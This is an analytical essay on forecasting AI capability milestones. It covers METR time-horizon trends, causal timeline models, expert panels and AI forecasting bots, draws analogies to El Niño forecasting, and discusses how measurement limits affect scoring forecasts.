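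Progress then fell short of expectations. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Greenblatt recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, and he thought this might produce a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. He judged that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without a very large jump.

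Analysts also disagreed about how much the pace had changed:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2024 models | 143 days | 5.9-fold |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Kokotajlo, current pace in April 2026 | 4 months | 8-fold |

The last row comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo had assumed 5.5 months until then, and changed his estimate partly because METR had moved to a larger set of tasks. Two estimates for 2024 differ by 42 days. A forecaster who knew the method had changed would still not have known which pace to use.

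Some of the apparent speed-up could come from the scale, since horizons grow easily through the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. That stretch can't explain Greenblatt's figures, which show faster progress in 2025 than in 2024 even though the leading models had by then passed 30 minutes.

The Mythos jump shows how hard it is to recognise a change of method even after it has happened. Anthropic credited human research but withheld the details. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the company's estimates of how much progress sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimate is 1.86-fold if the new trend starts with Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it starts with Opus 4.6, the next release. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

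Forecasts of AI progress were too low before the reasoning models, roughly right or too high in 2025, and too low again in 2026. This looks more like slippage than a predictability barrier. IRI's archive shows slippage in El Niño models, which start events too late and keep them going too long. AI forecasters assume the most recent pace will continue. The evidence is limited to two or three changes of pace, and AI companies don't announce the next one in advance, so outsiders can't tell when the pace is about to change during a forecast period.

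### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, small errors in a forecast can grow, much as a small warming grows once the ocean and the winds start to reinforce each other. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace. If the pace stays there, a year brings as much progress as 24 months did before. If the pace rises smoothly and doubles once during the year, the total is about 35 months, and if it doubles three times, about 81, even though today's pace is the same in all three cases.

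The speed-up seems to have begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

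Many forecasters had expected less. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. By 10 November he and his co-authors on *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) all thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They called the acceleration "very unexpected".

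Some of this surprise was avoidable. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report. He also notes that data from public models alone are consistent with one step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, and that the faster pace appears only when the analysis includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Forecasters outside the company lacked data on the current pace as well as the current level. Some statistical ENSO models lose less skill in spring when given subsurface ocean data, and access to internal results might similarly help AI forecasters.

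This phase is much harder to recognise than spring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though Anthropic had not concluded this at the time. In November Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" another of its thresholds, for a doubling of the pace due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that the company had already met that threshold.

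The measurements are also getting worse as the phase begins. METR used to measure AI's effect on developers with a randomised trial, in which chance decided whether they could use AI on a task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls that method unreliable now, because some developers refuse to take part or withhold the tasks they expect AI to speed up most. METR's time horizons are unreliable above 16 hours. ENSO forecasters' instruments, by contrast, work as well in April as in October.

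Of the three candidates, this one's mechanism is most like the spring barrier's. But the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the estimate was 1.4 times when METR included all developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The phase is still under way, so nobody knows whether forecasting skill will recover afterwards.

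### Where the climate comparison breaks down

Spring comes every year, so a twenty-year archive contains about twenty crossings of the barrier. AI releases follow no such cycle. Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview two months after that, and Opus 4.7 nine days later. An announced but unmeasured model can still mark a barrier, but without a cycle, forecasters can't tell how far away the next crossing is.

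AI also lacks stable long-run frequencies like those used as the baseline for El Niño. The nearest substitute is the trend, which has been steady over long periods. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated recent models on the larger set of tasks and found the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days. The recent pace is faster, so the baseline depends on which years a forecaster includes. ENSO's frequencies also shift, as the change of index in 2026 showed, but much more slowly.

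A deeper problem is that forecast errors from different years may not be comparable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do for warming. Doublings of the horizon aren't equal gains either, so an error of one doubling in 2023 may differ in size from an error of one doubling in 2026. This makes it doubtful to compare errors before and after a phase.

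AI forecasters also lack settled equations. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports strong disagreement about whether horizons should grow faster than exponentially as computing power and algorithms improve, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". The lack of equations is a bigger problem for finding a barrier than for forecasting itself. ENSO-CLIPER did as well as the physical models in 1997–98 with no equations of motion. But to find a barrier, climate researchers can run a model from hundreds of past starting points and see where its skill drops, and AI researchers have no trusted model to run.

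The shortage of independent events is the most serious obstacle. Nguyen and Fithian had 26 AIs, many of which share methods and developers. If crossing a phase made no difference, a forecast that crosses it would be equally likely to do better or worse than a matched one that doesn't. The crossing forecast would then do worse in five cases out of five about 3% of the time by chance, so even modest evidence requires at least five crossings. The AI record has perhaps three, and they overlap.

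Finally, forecasts don't affect the Pacific, but they might change what AI companies and governments do. Sempere (discussed below) calls one version of this the "prevention paradox". A forecast that some danger is likely leads people to reduce it, and the forecast then looks wrong. Forecasters could instead predict what would happen if nobody acted, but once somebody acts, there is no outcome to score that forecast against.

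The effect can also run the other way. Sempere quotes a 2023 post in which OpenAI's Sam Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, with doing more than anyone to accelerate AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly share METR's time horizon chart, and a Google DeepMind engineer called it many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal. Nobody has measured how much any of this changes the pace of AI progress. A panel's median forecast for next December's record probably changes it very little, while a widely believed forecast of superhuman AI within a year could prompt a pause or a race. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that current timelines would lengthen if companies or governments agreed to slow down.

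### Habits learned on short questions

Even without a barrier, skill at short lead times might not carry over to long ones. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argues that people who forecast events a few weeks or months ahead learn habits suited to those questions. One is to expect things to change more slowly than people think, which is usually right over a few months but may be badly wrong over decades. Forecasters may also not know where an intuition came from, so they can't tell when to drop it.

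He adds that a forecaster who always predicts no change can have the better record for a long time. An event with a 2% chance each year, such as a severe pandemic, has a 67% chance of not occurring in 20 years. If it doesn't occur, someone who said 0% every year scores better than someone who correctly said 2%. ENSO has a close parallel in persistence forecasts, which assume that current conditions will continue. They do well while an event is under way and do worst when forecasting summer.

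The 2022 tournament fits his argument. Superforecasters, who had earned the title mostly on short-term questions, gave lower probabilities than specialists to the AI developments that followed. They have since raised their expectations. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 to 7.89, and the experts' by 0.20 to 8.06. Superforecasters now also expect eight-hour horizons earlier than experts do. They seem able to correct their habits, at least after several years of surprises.

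Sempere mentions some evidence that long-range forecasts can be accurate, which could be used to argue against him, but it shows little skill unless the forecasters did better than always giving the base rate. Experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead with a Brier score of 0.07. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. But if such changes happen about 8% of the time, always saying 8% also scores about 0.07.

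The better reply is to compare forecasting with the alternatives. Essays, scenarios and the opinions of prominent thinkers also depend on habits, and most are never scored. Sempere himself thinks moving from forecasts to scenario planning could be a mistake, because scenario writers may assume even more strongly that they know what is coming, and there may be no sign when their scenarios are wrong. He suggests, with reservations, weighting people's long-range forecasts by their accuracy on short-range questions, which is reasonable if the weights stay modest. But weighting doesn't address his other worry, that the true explanation may be missing from every forecaster's list, as the rise of large language models was missing from many observers' lists.

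### What data could show a barrier

To find a barrier, forecasters would have to predict the same target repeatedly, at several lead times. Very few such series of forecasts exist for AI. Cotra forecast the end-2026 horizon in January and again a few weeks later. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues revise their dates for automated coding and research every few months, but nobody can score those dates because the milestones haven't arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel meets monthly, but the first question it repeated was about AI's importance by 2040, which can't resolve for years.

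A useful series would ask the same people every month for a full distribution of the leading score at the end of each of the next eight quarters. They would also estimate the current value, including models not yet measured. Whoever ran it would note on the day whether an announced model was awaiting results. The possible sources of error should then leave different patterns:

| Source of error | What the forecasts would show |
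|---|---|
| Lead time alone | Errors grow with lead time, whatever phase lies in between |
| Unmeasured models | Errors are larger whenever an announced model awaits results, by a similar number of doublings at every lead time |
| New training method | Every forecast issued before the change misses in the same direction, and later ones recover |
| AI speeding up research | Errors grow faster than lead time, and new forecasts don't recover until the pace settles |

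Unmeasured models are the easiest source to test, since several major models a year could give five crossings within a year or two. Changes of training method are rarer and may need a decade. The series would also need a measure that can still tell strong models apart. Kinniment and colleagues mention this difficulty in the title of their November update, which describes capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

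An analyst could start now by hindcasting the trend line. For each month since 2023, they would fit the trend to the horizons METR had published by then, project it over several lead times, and check whether the errors cluster around late 2024 or early 2026. The hindcasts have to use the values forecasters could see at the time, because in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had affected its earlier measurements. METR's page lists the date of each addition, and its raw data are public.

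## Combining trend lines, causal models and expert panels for AI milestones

A forecaster can estimate the longest AI time horizon next December by extending the trend, modelling what drives it, asking a panel of people, or asking an AI system. ENSO forecasters combine models and judgement every month. AI forecasters could do the same, but their methods are less tested and overlap more in the data they use.

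### Trend lines

A trend line is the counterpart of a statistical ENSO model. It costs little and ignores causes, and its main weakness is that the forecaster has to choose which years to fit. On 14 January 2026, when Cotra made her forecast, the record was 4 hours 49 minutes. Three published estimates of the pace lead to quite different records by 31 December:

| Pace | Growth in a year | Projected record |
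|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 207 days | 3.4-fold | 16 hours |
| Doubling every 143 days | 5.9-fold | 26 hours |
| Tenfold a year | 10-fold | 44 hours |

The tenfold figure comes from *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January update. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending. The top and bottom rows differ by 1.5 doublings.

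Forecasters can test such choices on past data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which steepens over time, and checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models. Such a test can only detect a change that has already begun, so it wouldn't have predicted reasoning models in 2023.

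### Causal models

A trend line can't account for changes in the causes of the trend. A chip shortage would slow AI progress, and AI that does part of the research would speed it up. Causal models include these factors, which makes them the nearest equivalent of dynamical ENSO models.

The best known is the AI Futures Model, from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its central quantity, effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. In the first stage, AI gradually takes over coding, until a company could replace its whole coding staff with an "Automated Coder". In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and becomes a "Superhuman AI Researcher" that makes human AI researchers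 obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself. The group runs the model many times with different parameter values to get a range of dates.

Thomas Kwa built a simpler version with 8 parameters instead of 33, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has two main equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,[\ln(CS) - \ln E]\big)$$

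$S$ is software efficiency, $C$ is computing power, $L$ is the number of human researchers, and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so human labour counts double when AI does half of the tasks and a hundredfold when AI does 99%. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and $\beta$ sets how much harder improvement gets as software improves. In the second equation, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the time-horizon fit. AI can do half of the tasks when effective compute, $CS$, reaches $E$, and $v$ sets how fast the share rises after that.

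A rough calculation shows where the dates come from. Kwa assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of research tasks at that point, the middle of his range, and that growth stays constant. The date when AI can do 99% of the tasks then depends on $v$:

| Growth in effective compute that takes AI from 50% to 73% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
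|---|---|
| 4.5-fold (fast end of Kwa's range) | start of 2029 |
| 17-fold (middle) | autumn 2031 |
| 67-fold (slow end) | spring 2034 |

In Kwa's full simulation, automation also speeds up research, and growth in computing slows after 2029. The median date is 2032. Nobody has measured $v$ well, and in his analysis $v$ and $\beta$ delay the date more than any other parameter.

ENSO modellers can check their equations against decades of hindcasts. Kwa wanted to test his model on data from before 2026 but thought it probably impossible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. The AI Futures group acknowledges that it based only some of its parameters on data and guessed the others by intuition. Kwa found that changing one of them, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

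The group's dates have also moved a lot. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model, mostly because the group had changed how it modeled AI's effect on research, and only partly because of new evidence. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Older causal models also forecast progress that was too slow. Tom Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for human-level AI, but with updated figures for computing power and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

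Like the ENSO team, the group adjusts its model's output. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. In August 2026, Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

In August, Lifland and colleagues also changed how they estimate the date of the Automated Coder. They now combine three methods, based on time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Uplift gets the most weight. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every $D$ months, so the wait is

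$$D\,\log_2\frac{u_{\text{needed}}-1}{u_{\text{now}}-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives a wait of 21 months, until spring 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which he treated as roughly the lowest possible value, the wait would be 44 months.

The uplift figures rely heavily on Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, whose estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and judged that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues reply that a constant bias would barely affect the growth rate. Kwa (2026) estimated uplift from output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026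 as in 2021–24, and he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree.

### The November 2026 update

In August, the group judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved the expected arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, from about the end of 2028 in Kokotajlo's August forecast. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

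The main reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic, which used AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the score rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has since risen by about 29 a year, 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In August, the AI Futures Model had assumed a current pace of 15 points a year on Epoch's index.

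METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used that guess to derive a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI, which is close to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They judged the speed-up to be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

They then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

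| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software gains alone can sustain rapid growth | during 2027 |
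| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The last method treats METR's estimate as exact and relies on the few runs that were unlikely under the model. A more cautious method would weigh the old forecast against the new measurement. Suppose the August forecast was centred on 1.2 with a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7, and the measurement of 1.7 is about equally uncertain. The best estimate is then the geometric mean, about 1.4. A forecaster who has lost confidence in the August model would choose an estimate closer to 1.7. When the group also required runs to have a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the filtered model gave later dates, because growth between the two points was slower than in most of the runs.

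In Kwa's equations, a 1.7-fold speed-up caused only by extra labour requires effective labour to rise 5.9-fold if $\alpha$ is 0.3, near the top of his range. AI would then have to do 83% of research tasks, compared with the 25–50% Kwa assumed in January. With $\zeta$ at 0.6, however, doubling the computing power for experiments raises research output by a factor of 1.5 without any automation.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, defends the second explanation, replying that computing power for experiments is a likely cause. He had largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind about their implications. He also objects that the study has no bearing on the step from automated AI research to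 AI that outperforms experts in every field, which could depend on slow data collection outside AI. This is a good objection to the white-collar forecast but not to the forecast about AI research.

### Panels, crowds and AI forecasters

Panels and crowds combine many people's judgements, usually by taking the median. This works well on general questions. Metaculus reports that its crowd forecast, a median weighted towards recent answers, has ranked in the site's top ten in every two-year period since 2016. On AI questions, panel medians have tended to follow a recent trend, sometimes starting from an outdated value.

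In 2026, two tests compared AI systems' forecasts with those of the best human forecasters. The July results from one, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, a gap like the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. The figure was 14–16% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, since a small sample can hide a real difference.

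ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Software generates some from data series such as economic statistics, and AI matched superforecasters on those in May. AI has an advantage there because the work is mostly looking up data and base rates. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often require judgement about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on these. But the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

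From January to April 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 new questions on Metaculus. Metaculus scores each yes-or-no question as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. The bots' average was −1.25, with a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37, so they typically gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, their average was −20, or about 18% less probability.

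The two groups were nearly equal as teams, but the professionals were still ahead individually, taking nine of the top ten places in a joint ranking. Overall, the evidence suggests that the two groups perform about equally well on questions that resolve within a few months.

This probably doesn't carry over to AI milestones a year or more away. Metaculus's own bots all use a prompt that includes the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This suits the tournament, where 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved "no", but since 2021 it would have been bad advice for most questions about AI benchmark records.

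### What averaging can gain

By the formula for averaging ENSO models, four equally good sources reduce the typical error by these amounts:

| Correlation between errors | Four sources | Any number of sources, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | no limit |
| 0.5 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 11% |
| 0.91 (statistical and dynamical ENSO averages) | 3% | 5% |

Nobody has measured the correlation between AI forecasts from these methods, but it is probably high because the methods share inputs. Trend lines use METR's horizons or Epoch's index, and the AI Futures Model uses both. Kwa took his parameter values from other timeline models and from asking around. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel starts from METR's latest record.

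The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo chose a 5-month doubling time for uplift partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer than his own evidence suggested. Greenblatt had raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. In November, several prominent forecasters revised their views after the same METR report. Mowshowitz thought the AI Futures group had gone too far and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

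In August, Kokotajlo was struck that he got about the same date for the Automated Coder from time horizons, uplift and revenue, and he took this as some reason for more confidence. But he had guessed the parameters for all three, and within three months he changed his forecast because of one new measurement.

Forecasts built on the same data can also be biased in the same direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths implied by benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the trends implied tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data did and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap comes from measuring different things, since real work has less clear goals than benchmark tasks. But if Naam is right, averaging a trend line with a causal model fitted to the same benchmarks won't bring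 the forecast closer to real work.

Combining Metaculus bots has the same limit. A team of the two best bots did better than the best one alone, teams of up to ten did about as well as the pair, and larger teams did worse. The ten highest-scoring bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Averaging still protects a forecaster who can't tell which source is best, but several forecasts that use the same METR estimate should count as roughly one.

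### The hybrid method in doublings

In the hybrid ENSO method, people supply the expected value of a bell curve, and past errors determine its spread. AI forecasters could use this method with two changes. First, they should measure the curve in doublings, because time horizons grow by multiples. Second, they must take the spread directly from the typical error of past forecasts at the same lead time, because the ENSO formula starts from the index's normal variation, which a steadily growing record doesn't have.

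Each panelist would give only a median. The organisers would average these in doublings, so that 12 and 48 hours average to 24. If the result is $m$ and the typical error is $s$ doublings, the chance that the record exceeds $k$ hours is

$$P(\text{record} > k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\log_2(m/k)}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. Take Cotra's January median of 24 hours and two invented values for the typical error. The last column, also invented, has an error of 0.7 doublings below the median and 1.5 above it.

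| Chance that the record exceeds | Error of 1 doubling | Error of 1.5 doublings | Skewed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 72% | 65% | 80% |
| 48 hours | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| 100 hours | 2% | 9% | 9% |

Cotra's own percentiles imply an error of about 0.84 doublings, narrower than any of these on the upper side.

The error a forecast should allow for also depends on lead time. If an error of one doubling at twelve months comes from misjudging the pace of progress, it should be half a doubling at six months and two doublings at 24. If it comes from independent jumps, it grows with the square root of time, so it should be about 0.7 doublings at six months and 1.4 at 24.

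### Skewed errors and a thin record

A bell curve with a median of 24 hours and an error of 1.5 doublings gives a 6% chance that the year-end AI record will be below January's record of 4 hours 49 minutes. The record can't fall unless METR revises its measurements, so the simplest fix is to cut off that part of the curve and scale up the rest, which raises the chance of exceeding 48 hours from 25% to 27%.

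Unexpectedly strong models have also caused more surprises than unexpectedly slow years. That's a reason to give the curve a longer upper tail, as in the skewed column, but it doesn't mean the median is biased. ENSO forecasters remove bias by subtracting a model's average past error. In January 2026, doing the same for AI would have lowered a median that soon looked much too low, because Cotra's 2025 forecasts had been too high on four of five benchmarks. Bias also varies between groups. Todd found that it would have worked pretty well to assume that what AI company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18, while most other groups expected progress to be slower than it was.

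The spread is hard to estimate because so few forecasts have resolved. Cotra's and the panel's forecasts for the 2026 horizon do not resolve until 31 December. The 2025 survey's revenue forecast was off by 0.9 doublings, but revenue may not be a good guide to time horizons.

If forecasters had five independent past errors with a typical size of one doubling, the 95% interval for the true typical error would run from 0.6 to 2.5 doublings. With a median forecast of 24 hours, the chance of exceeding 48 hours would be between 5% and 34%. Student's t-distribution, which has thicker tails than a bell curve, allows for this uncertainty. It raises the chance of exceeding 100 hours from 2% to 5% with five past errors, and to 7% with three. If one model release caused several of the errors, the effective number of errors is smaller.

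With so little data, the case for replacing people's own intervals with a formula's is weaker for AI than it was for ENSO. The formula corrected the official ENSO forecasters' excess caution, but participants in the 2025 survey gave benchmark intervals of about the right width and revenue intervals that were too narrow. Until more forecasts resolve, a reasonable rule would be to use the wider of the panel's own spread and the spread of past errors.

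## How forecasts of AI milestones should be verified

Scoring a forecast requires a known outcome, and by spring 2026 METR could no longer measure one precisely. In May it put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite were 16 hours or longer. Forecasts of 20 hours and 50 hours would both fit that estimate.

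### A test without enough hard tasks

Strong models end up with nearly the same score on most benchmarks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024 and that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, leaving little room for improvement. METR's time-horizon estimate instead becomes very unstable when a model solves most of the longest tasks, because the point where the fitted curve crosses 50% success lies beyond the data.

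If a model's estimated time horizon depended only on five 16-hour tasks and a fixed slope of 0.86, solving three of the tasks would give a horizon of 26 hours, and solving four would give 80 hours. The real estimate moves less because all 228 tasks affect the fit. Even so, Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed Claude Opus 4.6's estimate from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

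According to a March note from METR (2026), the standard fit is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. A few failures there flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Reasonable alternative fits cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Held-out data can help choose between fits. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted each curve to four-fifths of the data and used proper scoring rules to judge its predictions for the rest. METR's standard method gives each AI its own slope. A version with one slope for all AIs did better on 11 of 12 measures, and Nguyen and Fithian's own models improved on that version.

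Longer tasks would solve the problem at the top of the range, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it.

### Two revisions in one year

METR changed its suite twice in 2026. In January, Time Horizon 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 others, mostly because the old versions were confusing, contained errors or were easy to cheat on. METR also moved to different software for running the tests. The same models got new horizons:

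| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks timed with human testers | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

When METR revised its task suite, the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the trend became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The revision also changes how wrong some past forecasts look. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, and GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short on the original suite and 1.2 short on the new one.

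The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included much longer tasks and some that need judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, Claude Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours in November 2025 would have become about 48 hours a year later, which roughly matches the reported working week.

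Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast of "the time horizon" therefore has to specify which of these tasks count.

### What survives a change of method

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler instead allowed for failed human attempts, small numbers of testers and tasks whose times were only estimates. This barely changed the doubling times, but counting the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%.

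On a logarithmic scale, if every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the slope of the trend stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, if METR's best testers did the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without data that METR hasn't published.

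Growth rates are also less robust than ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests, since it varied the human times but kept the same tasks. METR's January revision changed the tasks and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. So forecasts of growth are easier to verify than forecasts of absolute horizons, as long as the tasks stay the same.

### Does the horizon describe real work?

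If Naam is right about the gap between benchmark trends and companies' internal data, a forecast can correctly predict results on METR's test but still be wrong about the work people care about. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons and estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading model on 1 September 2026. He says the gap is growing and that his figure is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes.

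Part of the gap comes from his conversion. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a working week, or about 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be 7 to 10 hours, because 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as 80% horizons. That is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's figure, which is much less than 133 times but still a very large gap.

The human times also account for part of it, because METR's testers lack the background an employee has. METR says its durations probably overestimate how long an expert would take in their own job, so a two-hour task in the suite might take an insider much less time.

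Another possible explanation, which Naam lists among his critics' replies, is that some of the tasks staff give agents are impossible. Suppose 12% of tasks fail whatever their length, for example because of missing files or unclear instructions. An agent then has to succeed on 91% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. With a slope of 0.86, these failures shorten the 80% horizon by almost two thirds but the 50% horizon by only about a quarter.

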